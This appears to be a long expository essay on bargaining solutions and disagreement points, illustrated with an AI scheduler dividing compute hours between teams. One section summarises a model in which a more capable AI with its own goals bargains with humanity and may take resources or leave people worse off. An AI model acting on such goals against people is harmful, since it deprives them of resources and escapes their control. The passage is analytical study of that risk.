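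The egalitarian rule equalizes gains, which is meaningful only if utilities are measured on a common scale. If A's utility were 10x instead of x, the rule would cut A's share from 55.6 hours to 8.6, because A would reach any given level of utility with far fewer hours.

Even with the right scale, the rule can give a team less time when its project becomes urgent. If urgency made every hour worth ten times as much to B, B's share would fall from 34.4 hours to about 53 minutes, because A would need the rest of the budget to gain as much as B gained in those minutes. The utilitarian rule would give B all 90 hours. A way to compare utilities is therefore not enough to ensure that urgent projects get more time. Designers also have to decide whether a team that benefits more from each hour should get more hours or fewer.

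### The rules compared

The table below shows which conditions each rule meets. The entries for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution describe the original rule, without the repair for three or more parties.

| Condition | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficient | Yes | Guaranteed for two parties only | Weakly | Yes |
| Symmetric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
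| Independent of utility scale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody loses from new options that leave the ideal point unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody loses from any new options | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody does worse than at the disagreement point | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hours to A in the compute example | 60 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 67.5 |

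An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative would make every party better off, though one might help some parties without hurting the rest. The utilitarian rule maximizes total utility, so it can leave a party worse off than at the disagreement point unless designers exclude such outcomes.

No two-party rule satisfies all of Nash's axioms and also Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity, because each set of axioms leads to exactly one rule and the two rules differ. If the designers have no common scale for utilities, the practical choice is between these two rules. The Nash solution suits a scheduler whose administrators often adjust limits, because a limit that excludes only unused options does not change the split. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution may be easier to defend to two principals considering a new joint opportunity, because neither can lose from the opportunity unless it raises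 the other's ideal payoff.

### When the parties disagree about the rule

Parties who understand the rules will tend to support the ones that favour them. In the compute example, A prefers Nash's rule to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, B prefers the reverse, and A would like the utilitarian rule best. Besides the four rules discussed here, Kıbrıs describes rules that minimise the distance from the ideal point, and one that balances the range of outcomes each party would have preferred.

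In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes such a dispute between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, which would save $5 million. It asked for $4 million of the saving, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so an 80-20 split would give both sides roughly equal gains in utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up the $4 million. Both sides appealed to equality, but the partner measured each side's gain over having no deal, while Nalebuff's side measured each side's sacrifice from its ideal deal.

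Nash's axioms do not settle this kind of argument, because they can give different answers for gains and sacrifices. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe has no use for more than two-thirds. The axioms give each of them half when applied to gains, but a third to Abe and two-thirds to Bea when applied to sacrifices.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Abe 40 per cent of the broccoli and Bea 60 per cent under either description. Each gets 60 per cent of their ideal utility, so each also gives up 40 per cent. Getting the same division under both descriptions makes the rule harder to manipulate by reframing the problem. A utilitarian rule that first scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 has the same advantage, but it gives Abe two-thirds of the broccoli. Nalebuff shows that, under a weakened set of Nash's axioms, every efficient rule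 with this advantage must choose an outcome between those two.

### Bargaining over the rule

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) studies another approach, in which each party names the rule it favours and a procedure resolves any conflict. If the rules give different answers, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a party more than its own rule awarded it. The parties then apply both rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat the process if the answers still differ.

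Suppose A announces the Nash solution and B announces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

| Round | Hours for A under A's rule | Hours for A under B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 60 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 60 | 59.0 |
| 4 | 60 | 59.5 |

After the first round, A can have at most 60 hours and B at most 34.4. The Nash split of 60 and 30 is still available, so A's rule gives the same answer. B's ideal has fallen much further than A's, so B's rule now gives B less. Further removals keep reducing what B's rule gives B until both rules select the Nash split. B would have done just as well by announcing Nash's rule at the start. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to announce Nash's rule. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) reaches a similar result with a procedure that lets any number of parties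 announce any bargaining rule.

This is weaker support for Nash's rule than it appears, because the procedure works by removing options, and Nash's rule is designed to be unaffected by such removals. Youngsub Chun's *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai--Smorodinsky solution* (2003) modifies the procedure so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only optimal rule to announce. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (2014), Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn found that a single procedure leads to the Nash solution if the parties cannot revise their claims, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. Two principals who disagree about the rule would therefore have reason to disagree about the procedure too.

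The problem is more serious when each principal has its own AI agent and nobody can impose a procedure. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* considers agents that could all benefit from cooperating but disagree about the ideal agreement. In its experiments, agents that could adapt to each other's norms cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained, because an agent that readily accepts other norms can be exploited, and resisting exploitation makes it more likely that the agents reach no agreement.

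### The cheapest norm to sustain

In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which split a society could sustain at the lowest cost if people could take more than their share. The answer can be any of several familiar splits, depending on how the society punishes or detects deviations.

In one of Tatur's examples, two people are making something worth $1, and either can steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. To prevent theft, a fixed penalty must cover the difference between 60 cents and the smaller of the two promised shares. An equal split needs the smallest penalty, 10 cents, however much each person values the money. A 70-30 split needs 30 cents.

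Tatur also considers penalties that depend on detection. In the compute example, suppose either team can try to take extra hours by mislabelling its jobs, but gets nothing if the scheduler detects it.

If the chance of getting caught is the same for any amount, a team that cheats may as well try to take the whole budget. A team will refrain from cheating only if its promised utility is at least what it would expect from trying. The scheduler therefore needs enough monitoring to deter the team promised the smaller fraction of its maximum utility. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes that fraction as large as possible, so it needs the least monitoring.

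If the risk instead starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate with the amount taken, the scheduler mainly has to deter small thefts. The deterrence needed then depends on the percentage by which a little more time would raise each team's utility. The Nash split equalises these percentages, so it is the easiest to sustain.

| Split | Hours to A | Chance of detection needed if it is the same for any theft | Chance of detection needed for each extra 1 per cent of the budget taken, for small thefts |
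|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 45 | 50% | 2.0% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55.6 | 38% | 1.6% |
| Nash | 60 | 42% | 1.5% |
| Utilitarian | 67.5 | 50% | 2.0% |

Tatur also identifies all the splits that could be the easiest to sustain under some form of enforcement that treats both parties alike. In the compute example, these are the splits that give A between 45 and about 63.6 hours. The utilitarian split is outside that range, so under any such enforcement another split is at least as easy to sustain.

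The cheapest split favours whoever can steal more easily. If stealing the unfinished product costs one person 5 cents and the other nothing, the cheapest split gives the first person 47.5 cents and the second 52.5 cents. Its lower cost may be a practical reason to adopt the unequal split, but the person with the smaller share could fairly object that being worse at stealing is no reason to get less.

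## Disagreement points that reflect power

So far, both teams in the compute example would get nothing if they failed to agree. Suppose instead that A could rent time elsewhere worth as much to it as 27 hours on the shared cluster. A's disagreement utility is then 0.3 instead of zero. The budget and the teams' preferences haven't changed, but A's share rises by about ten hours.

If A's disagreement utility is d, the Nash solution maximises (x − d)√(1 − x). The square of this product peaks where 2(1 − x) = x − d, so

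x = (2 + d)/3.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both teams the same fraction of their largest possible gains. A can gain at most 1 − d. B can gain at most √(1 − d), because A would refuse any split worth less than d. Setting (x − d)/(1 − d) equal to √(1 − x)/√(1 − d) gives

x = 0.618 + 0.382d.

Each hour A can get elsewhere adds 20 minutes to its share under Nash's rule and about 23 minutes under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

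| What happens without an agreement | Hours to A (Nash) | Hours to A (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams get nothing | 60 | 55.6 |
| A gets 27 hours elsewhere, B gets nothing | 69 | 65.9 |
| B gets 27 hours elsewhere, A gets nothing | 34.1 | 33.8 |
| Each team gets 27 hours elsewhere | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| B gets nothing and destroys results worth 27 hours to A | 51 | 50.5 |

The same fallback helps B far more than it helps A, because B's first 27 hours give it 55 per cent of its maximum utility. In the last row, B has no fallback, only the ability to do damage. Under Nash's rule, A loses nine hours as a result, the same number it gains from its own fallback in the second row.

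Whether A's 27 hours should count also depends on when A can use them. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish a disagreement payoff, which a party gets while no agreement is in place, from an outside option, which it gets only by leaving the talks. They cite Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), who argued from theory and experiments that an outside option matters only if it is better than the deal a party would get anyway. A would not give up 60 hours to take 27, so its threat to leave is not credible and the split stays at 60 and 30. If A could get 70 hours elsewhere, it would get 70 hours of the shared budget, or 83 if those 70 hours were treated as a disagreement payoff.

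### Choosing a threat

In these examples, the disagreement point is fixed before the parties bargain. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to parties who can influence it by making threats:

1. Each party commits to a threat, which is what it will do if they reach no agreement.
2. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
3. The parties get the Nash bargaining solution for that point.

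Both parties know the third step in advance, so each chooses the threat that leads to the best agreement for itself. A party may choose a threat it would hate to carry out, because it expects an agreement.

The model becomes simpler if the parties can pay each other and value every extra dollar equally, which economists call transferable utility. Let M be the most that the two can earn together, and let t₁ and t₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. They split the gain from agreeing equally, so the first party gets

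t₁ + (M − t₁ − t₂)/2 = M/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2,

and the second gets M/2 − (t₁ − t₂)/2. The threats affect the result only through the difference t₁ − t₂. The first party wants to make the difference as large as possible and the second wants to make it as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. If v is the value of that game, meaning the difference when both play it optimally, the parties get M/2 + v/2 and M/2 − v/2.

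*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two hot-dog vendors, here called Alice and Bob. Each can sell at the airport, which has 80 customers, or at the beach, which has 200. Alice earns $3 per customer and Bob earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| Alice sells at | Bob sells at | Alice's profit | Bob's profit | Total | Difference |
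|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | $120 | $40 | $160 | $80 |
| Airport | Beach | $240 | $200 | $440 | $40 |
| Beach | Airport | $600 | $80 | $680 | $520 |
| Beach | Beach | $300 | $100 | $400 | $200 |

Alice and Bob earn the largest total, $680, when Alice sells at the beach and Bob sells at the airport. In the game over the difference, each does better by threatening to sell at the beach, whatever the other threatens, so v is $200. Alice gets 340 + 100 = $440, and Bob gets 340 − 100 = $240. Alice therefore sells at the beach and pays Bob $160.

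Kalai and Kalai reach the same result by splitting the original game into two. In the first, both vendors get the average of their profits, so they want the same outcome and can get $340 each. In the second, each vendor gets half the difference between their own profit and the other vendor's. This game is worth $100 to Alice and −$100 to Bob. Each vendor's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the sum of their values in the two games.

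With transferable utility, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all split the gain equally, because every dollar that one party gives up goes to the other. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that the earlier solutions with variable threats, each built on one of these rules, all coincide with the CoCo value in this case. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman) defines a similar value for any number of parties.

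The CoCo value requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral parties. Nash's model also assumes that the parties would carry out their threats if the talks failed, even if they no longer wanted to. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

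### The case for counting power

If team A has a good enough alternative, it will reject even a fair split, and team B will get nothing. A scheduler that ignored A's alternative for the sake of fairness would then fail both teams.

But this argument only supports guaranteeing A a minimum. If A's alternative is worth 27 hours, A has no reason to walk away from 45 or 60 hours. The extra nine hours that A gets under Nash's rule need another justification. One justification is that the teams don't have to use the scheduler. If A expects to get 69 hours by bargaining with B directly, it has little reason to accept 60 from an arbiter. This argument is good when the principals could bargain on their own, but weak when a common employer can tell them to use the scheduler.

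### What threats cost

John Rawls objected on principle to basing justice on the power to threaten, but there is also a practical objection. Suppose Bob could spread a rumour that would cost Alice $200 a day wherever she sold, at a cost of $10 to himself. The rumour would reduce every difference in the table by $190, so v would fall from $200 to $10. Alice would then get $345 and Bob $335, so Bob would gain $95 a day without ever spreading the rumour.

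Bob would therefore pay up to $95 a day for the ability to make this threat, and so would Alice if she could make an equally harmful one against him. If the ability costs $90, each should buy it whether or not the other does. Their threats then cancel out, and both are $90 worse off than if neither had bought it.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties who both claim a piece of land. Each party divides its resources between productive work and "guns", which can also stand for spending on lawyers or lobbying. More guns improve a party's chance of winning a fight, and therefore its disagreement payoff, but leave fewer resources for production. Because land has diminishing returns, both parties prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble for all of it, so they divide the land by a rule they know in advance instead of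 fighting.

If the parties are identical, each gets half the land under any of the rules, so everything they spend on guns is wasted. They spend the most under the egalitarian rule, less under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and the least under the equal-sacrifice rule, which makes both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. Under the egalitarian rule, guns directly increase their owner's claim, while both parties bear the cost because there is less to share. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, guns reduce their owner's ideal payoff and help only by reducing the other party's.

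The compute example shows the same order. The table gives A's reward for securing 27 hours elsewhere that it will never use.

| Rule | A's hours with no fallback | A's hours with a 27-hour fallback | Reward in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 55.6 | 69.7 | 14.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55.6 | 65.9 | 10.3 |
| Nash | 60 | 69 | 9.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | 55.6 | 63.5 | 7.9 |

Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proofs because it was hard to compare with the other rules, but in their simulations it behaved most like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They also found that when the parties are very different, there may be no rule that is best for both. Equal sacrifice also has a drawback for an AI scheduler, because it compares the teams' utilities directly and therefore needs a common scale.

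Still, the study gives principals a selfish reason to agree early on a rule that mostly ignores threats. Roughly equal parties would all save what they would otherwise spend on threatening each other.

### Rules that resist threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor looks for a rule that does not reward people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms, so any other rule must break at least one. Diffractor drops the axiom that gaining an extra option never makes a party worse off.

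Diffractor points out that this harmless-sounding axiom fails in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you get a steering wheel, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time.

The axiom also explains why the CoCo value rewards threats. Suppose Bob had to sell at the beach and spread the rumour. Alice might reasonably pay him to accept some other arrangement. The axiom then implies that Bob must do at least as well when he is also free not to spread the rumour. Diffractor replies that Alice's willingness to pay Bob when he cannot avoid hurting her doesn't commit her to paying him when he can.

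Diffractor first proposes splitting the gain equally from a more believable disagreement point, where each party's fallback is its best response to the other's. The fallback may be a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties coordinate through a shared random signal and neither would gain by departing from its part alone. Bob's rumour costs him $10 and earns him nothing if the talks fail, so it cannot be part of such a fallback. In the fallback, both vendors would sell at the beach, and the agreement would still give Alice $440 and Bob $240.

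But many games have more than one correlated equilibrium, and the proposal doesn't specify which to use. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what a group could expect to get on its own, since that depends on whether the others cooperate. A commenter on the post suggests using whatever happens when talks break down, but adds that nobody observes this when the parties reach an agreement.

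Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For the two vendors it works as follows:

1. Alice moves first and chooses the beach. Bob's best response is also the beach, where he would earn $100.
2. Alice pays Bob just enough to do what maximises their total instead. He would earn $80 at the airport, so she pays him $20 and keeps $580.
3. Now Bob moves first and chooses the beach. Alice's best response is also the beach, where she would earn $300. She would earn $240 at the airport, so Bob could pay her $60 to go there and keep $140.
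4. That arrangement earns only $440 in total. Alice proposes the $680 arrangement, guarantees Bob his $140 and keeps $540.
5. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders, which is $560 for Alice and $120 for Bob.

Spreading the rumour doesn't help Bob when he moves first. It would lower what Alice earns from her best response by $200, but it would lower the total they could earn together by at least as much, so he couldn't get any more from her.

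| Rule | Alice and Bob without the rumour | Alice and Bob if Bob could spread it |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | $440, $240 | $345, $335 |
| Equal gains from an equilibrium | $440, $240 | $440, $240 |
| ROSE value | $560, $120 | $560, $120 |

A rule can resist threats and still be unfair. The ROSE value gives Bob only half of his original CoCo value, and only $20 more than he would earn without an agreement. He could object that selling at the beach was never a threat, because he would do it anyway.

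The compute teams can't transfer utility to each other directly. For such cases, Diffractor introduces an imaginary currency, whose exchange rate is the rate at which a small change in the split would trade one party's utility for the other's. The method gives A 50 hours and B 40, even if B becomes able to destroy A's results. If A can get 27 hours elsewhere, its share rises to 62 hours, because B can no longer claim a split that A would refuse. The method therefore takes account of A's ability to leave but not B's ability to do damage, which is roughly the distinction needed to justify counting power.

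The ROSE value still has weaknesses. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, so the parties have to choose among them. The value also resists only those threats that do the same damage whatever the other party does. Alice may still benefit from committing to an action that ruins Bob unless he gives in, although her reward then depends on how much she could gain by it rather than how badly it would hurt him.

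### Threats by groups

When an AI system serves three or more principals, some of them can threaten to leave together. Ray and Vohra extend Nash's solution to such cases by maximising the product of the parties' gains among the outcomes that no group can block. The groups' threats limit which outcomes are allowed, but they are not subtracted from anyone's utility the way individual disagreement payoffs are. A group that could not do better by leaving does not affect the result.

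Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share 90 hours, and each values every hour equally. Alice and Bob could leave together and get 72 hours, but any other pair, or any one person alone, would get nothing.

| Threats that the rule recognises | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Alice and Bob leave and divide the 72 hours in any way | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Alice and Bob leave and divide the 72 hours as the rule itself would | 36 | 27 | 27 |

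The last row is Ray and Vohra's own solution. They argue that a group that leaves must also bargain internally by the same rule, and that Alice and Bob would then get 36 hours each. Giving Alice 36 hours is enough to defeat this threat, because she would gain nothing by leaving. The rule could equally give the 36 hours to Bob instead.

Bob may not accept this for long, because he could offer Alice 40 of the 72 hours and keep 32, leaving them both better off. Ray and Vohra's rule excludes this offer because Alice and Bob would not divide the hours that way if they bargained by the rule. If a scheduler's designers doubt that a breakaway pair would follow the rule, the split that gives Carol 18 hours is safer, though worse for her.

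### When one party is a more capable AI

In all these cases, an AI system could compute the split for the parties. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) instead models AI as one of the parties. Humanity and the population of AI systems, which may have goals of their own, bargain over a fixed stock of resources. They divide the resources using a weighted Nash product that can favour the party with more bargaining power.

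Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from what people had before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement payoff. If a breakdown would cost them some of what they had, an agreement can be peaceful and efficient and still leave them worse off than they were before AI. They could lose some of what they had even without a war, for example if an AI outbid them for land and energy.

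If the AI doesn't care about people, they can stay as well off as before only if they have enough leverage. They have some leverage as long as the AI depends on what they supply or they could impose costs on it. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that in Mohseni's model people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. If they can't impose any costs, their cooperation must account for more than a fifth of the AI's output. Otherwise the AI would do better by keeping all the resources and managing without people. Even when people have enough leverage to make a good agreement possible, an AI with much more bargaining power may give them only what it takes to keep them working.

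When the AI no longer needs people and they can't make it worse off, the outcome depends on how much weight it gives to their welfare. In the same example, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 76 per cent if it can produce 10 units of its goal from all the resources, and at least 97 per cent if it can produce 100. These percentages depend on the units chosen, but for any fixed units the required weight approaches 100 per cent as the AI becomes more capable.

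The conclusion depends on assumptions that Mohseni states but doesn't derive. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less, gains bargaining power and can do more damage if talks fail, while the harm people can do to it shrinks relative to what it produces. But if new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI might never stop needing people. The result about near-perfect alignment also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people would leave them no worse off if talks failed.

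The model therefore doesn't directly describe an AI scheduler with no goals of its own, though a weaker form of the problem can arise if principals send agents of unequal ability to bargain for them. Mohseni also considers the case where AI remains a tool. Whoever controls the AI is then the more powerful party, and the outcome for everyone else depends on how much the controllers care about them.

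## Disagreement points that reflect entitlement

A bargaining rule can ignore invented threats and still favour whoever minds a breakdown less. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, examined such a case, in which a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter live next to each other and suffer from each other's playing. Luke, the pianist, and Matthew, the trumpeter, want an arbitrator to divide the evenings between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities:

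| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke only | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

If Luke and Matthew don't agree, both play every evening. That is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence, so he can hold out more easily. Game theorists call this a threat advantage.

Suppes's *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958) explains that Braithwaite's arbitrator first works out what each musician would threaten if he wanted to do as well as possible relative to the other, which here means playing every evening. The arbitrator then raises both utilities by equal amounts from that point until no further joint gain is possible.

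Comparing amounts of utility between people requires a common scale. Braithwaite sets one by assuming that Luke and Matthew would each gain the same amount by switching from protecting his own payoff to limiting the other's, if the other musician kept protecting his own. This makes one unit of Matthew's utility worth 1.2 of Luke's, and Luke gets 17 evenings for every 26 of Matthew's. Suppes doubted that Braithwaite's geometrical arguments for this assumption would persuade the musicians.

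Other rules favour Matthew too. The table gives Luke's share of the evenings, with gains measured first from both playing and then from silence.

| Rule | Luke's share, measured from both playing | Luke's share, measured from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7% | 31% |
| Egalitarian, on the scales above | 30% | 52% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 36% | 44% |
| Equal gains on Braithwaite's scale | 40% | 60% |

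On Braithwaite's scale, moving the baseline from noise to silence exactly swaps the musicians' shares.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined that Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke was playing. Matthew would then gain nothing from an agreement, so the method would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls thought this result was wrong, and that the theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Stark (2009) reports in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice at all.

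Stark illustrates the complaint with Marty and Mary, who will get $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares, so she can insist on $75. Marty agrees and both gain, but on Rawls's view the split is still unjust because it reflects Mary's bargaining strength.

### Removing the gains from harm

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to keep bargaining but remove threats from it. Under a condition he adapts from John Locke, nobody may make others worse off before bargaining starts than they would have been without any interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. From that baseline, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the smallest fraction of their possible gain that any party receives. For two parties, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

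In the compute example, A could rent 27 hours elsewhere even if B didn't exist, so those hours count toward A's disagreement point and A gets 65.9 hours of the shared budget. If B can instead destroy results worth 27 hours to A, that ability doesn't affect the disagreement point, and A gets 55.6 hours. A would get only 50.5 if the sabotage set the disagreement point.

The musicians are a harder case. Without a neighbour, each could play every evening undisturbed, which would presumably be worth 1 to him, and no agreement can give them both that much. Each could also say that he plays only to avoid ending up worse off than he would be alone, so Gauthier's condition may allow them both to keep playing. The baseline works better when the parties create something together than when they mainly get in each other's way.

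*Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) sets out and then rejects a practical argument for such a baseline. As with the two hot-dog vendors, rewarding the power to harm can lead both parties to spend on threats that cancel out. They avoid that waste if gains from harm don't count, so it seems even selfish people should prefer Gauthier's baseline.

Koons replies that a society could avoid the same waste by using a hypothetical conflict. It could ask how each person would do in a fight given only their native strengths and weaknesses, ignoring everything they had spent on weapons or defences. Nobody would then gain by arming, but the strong would still get more. If B's engineers were unusually good at breaking into storage systems, B would get extra hours for that talent without using it or training for it. The waste that threats cause is therefore a reason not to reward investment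 in them, but it doesn't show that the strong should get no reward.

Gauthier's baseline therefore needs a moral argument as well. It also requires people to keep a bargain they would have made in a situation they were never in, and someone who cares only about their own utility may see no reason to do that.

### Four baselines compared

Gauthier's baseline is one of several that don't simply copy the balance of power. The table compares four baselines for the compute example. For the status quo, suppose A now uses 54 hours and B uses 18, and the other 18 go unused because the teams can't agree about them. For the no-interaction baseline, suppose neither team could have afforded a cluster alone.

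| Baseline | What it assumes | Baseline utilities (A, B) | Hours to A under Nash's rule | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Present use is legitimate | 0.60, 0.45 | 63.4 | Whoever already has more |
| No interaction | Each party owns what it could achieve alone | 0, 0 | 60 | Whoever needs the other less |
| Lottery over who decides | Each party has an equal claim to control | 0.50, 0.50 | 56.8 | Whoever minds gambling less |
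| Equal division | Each party has an equal claim to the resource | 0.50, 0.71 | 45 | Whoever is weaker or more cautious |

The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, and using it assures everyone that an agreement won't leave them with less than they have now. But it protects A's larger share regardless of how A got it. If teams expect their current use to become the baseline, they have a reason to fill the cluster with pointless jobs before the talks begin.

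Under the no-interaction baseline, a principal gets a larger share if it could do well without the others, and that ability may come from wealth. If A could have bought a 54-hour cluster on its own, its share would rise from 60 hours to 78.

In the lottery, a coin toss decides which team gets the whole budget of 90 hours. Each team has an expected utility of 0.5, and both can do better by agreeing on a split. Their chances are equal, but B dislikes the gamble more than A does, so A still gets well over half of the budget in the agreement.

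A lottery also works for joint decisions, where there may be nothing to divide equally. Two principals who need a single policy can always draw lots over who chooses it. The weakness is that a party gains if its favourite outcome is bad for the other. Suppose that A, if it won the lottery, would use the budget in a way that also reduced B's utility by half of B's maximum. B's baseline would fall to 0.25, and Nash's rule would then give A 67.5 hours instead of 56.8. A would have to want that use for its own sake, but the rule would still reward A for it.

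Equal division leaves the teams nothing to bargain over when the hours are identical, since any move from 45 hours each would hurt one of them. Both teams can gain from a trade when they prefer different hours. In the day and night example, the trade that gives A all the day hours and B all the night hours is also the Nash solution when equal division is the disagreement point.

Rawls chose equality as the benchmark. In Stark's account, Rawls asks what principles people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents or social position. They would first choose an equal division of wealth, then allow inequality only as far as it made the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls called this condition the difference principle.

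An equal benchmark doesn't determine the final split if the total can grow. Suppose A would add machines to the cluster in return for a larger share. The teams could move from 45 hours each to 60 for A and 50 for B, or to 75 for A and 47 for B. Either option gives both teams more than equal division does. The difference principle selects the first, and maximising total hours selects the second.

Rawls defended the difference principle by starting from equal division and moving to other divisions as long as everyone gains. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that people need not consider the options in that order and could compare equal division directly with the split of 75 and 47. If they adopted that split, moving to 60 and 50 would make A worse off. Otsuka supports the difference principle on other grounds, but the objection shows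 that people who agree on the baseline still have to choose a rule.

### Rights and minimum shares

Bargaining theory can also answer Rawls by appealing to rights. Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, argues that rational agents can use a moral rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian concern for others to choose the highest possible disagreement points and treat them as rights. If everyone has the same strong rights, nobody gains bargaining power from a breakdown.

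To divide what remains, Studtmann derives a "Kantian solution" that is efficient, symmetric and independent of utility scale, and never makes anyone lose when options are added. No ordinary bargaining rule has all of these properties. The Kantian solution can have them because it isn't always feasible, so Studtmann treats it as an ideal for practical rules such as Nash's to approach. A scheduler would still need one of those rules to produce an actual split.

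Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) makes a more modest proposal for people who disagree so deeply that they share no moral principles and would fight if they couldn't settle their conflict. Moehler argues that they should each start from a minimum standard of living, if there is enough for everyone, and divide the rest according to bargaining power. A bargain based on power alone would be unstable, because people whose basic needs go unmet have a reason to take what they can by force.

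Such a minimum can greatly change the split. If A could rent 27 hours elsewhere and B has no alternative, Nash's rule gives A 69 hours and B 21. Suppose a team needs 18 hours to keep its project going. B's 21 hours already exceed that, but Moehler's principle applies the minimum to B's disagreement point as well as its final share. Setting B's disagreement utility at the value of 18 hours gives A 51.4 hours and B 38.6.

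Moehler wanted to derive this principle from self-interest alone. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone*, rebuild the argument as a repeated game in which two people have to settle on the same principle or fight. Moehler's discussion seems to give the two people only three options: one takes everything, the other takes everything, or both follow Moehler's principle. Messina and Wiens conclude that the argument succeeds only with assumptions beyond ordinary self-interested rationality. The principle may still be good, but its supporters have to defend the minimum on moral grounds.

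### Claims to a fixed amount

A party can also be entitled to a particular amount, for example under a contract or a will. These claims conflict when they add up to more than there is to divide. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness is entirely about how to treat such claims. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, when all the claims are equally strong, his theory reduces to the principle that equal claims should be treated equally. When claims are unequal, people disagree about what fairness requires.

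In an example from the Talmud, a man dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300, and his estate is too small to pay them all.

| Estate | Creditor owed 100 | Creditor owed 200 | Creditor owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is an equal division, the third is proportional to the claims, and the second is neither. Scholars puzzled over the numbers for centuries, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that a single rule produces all three rows.

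The rule comes from another Talmudic case, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second concedes half to the first, and they divide the disputed half equally, so the first gets three-quarters and the second gets a quarter.

Any two of the three creditors divide their combined share in this way. When the estate is 200, the creditors owed 100 and 200 have 125 between them. The first can claim at most 100 and so concedes 25 to the second. They split the disputed 100 equally, which leaves them with 50 and 75, as in the table. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any estate and any set of claims, exactly one division satisfies this rule for every pair.

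An AI scheduler would face the same problem if an operator promised more time than the cluster has. Suppose the cluster has 90 hours, and the operator promised all 90 to A and 45 to B. B claims only 45 hours, so B concedes the other 45 to A. They split the remaining 45 equally, which gives A 67.5 hours and B 22.5. Dividing the time in proportion to the promises would give A 60 hours and B 30.

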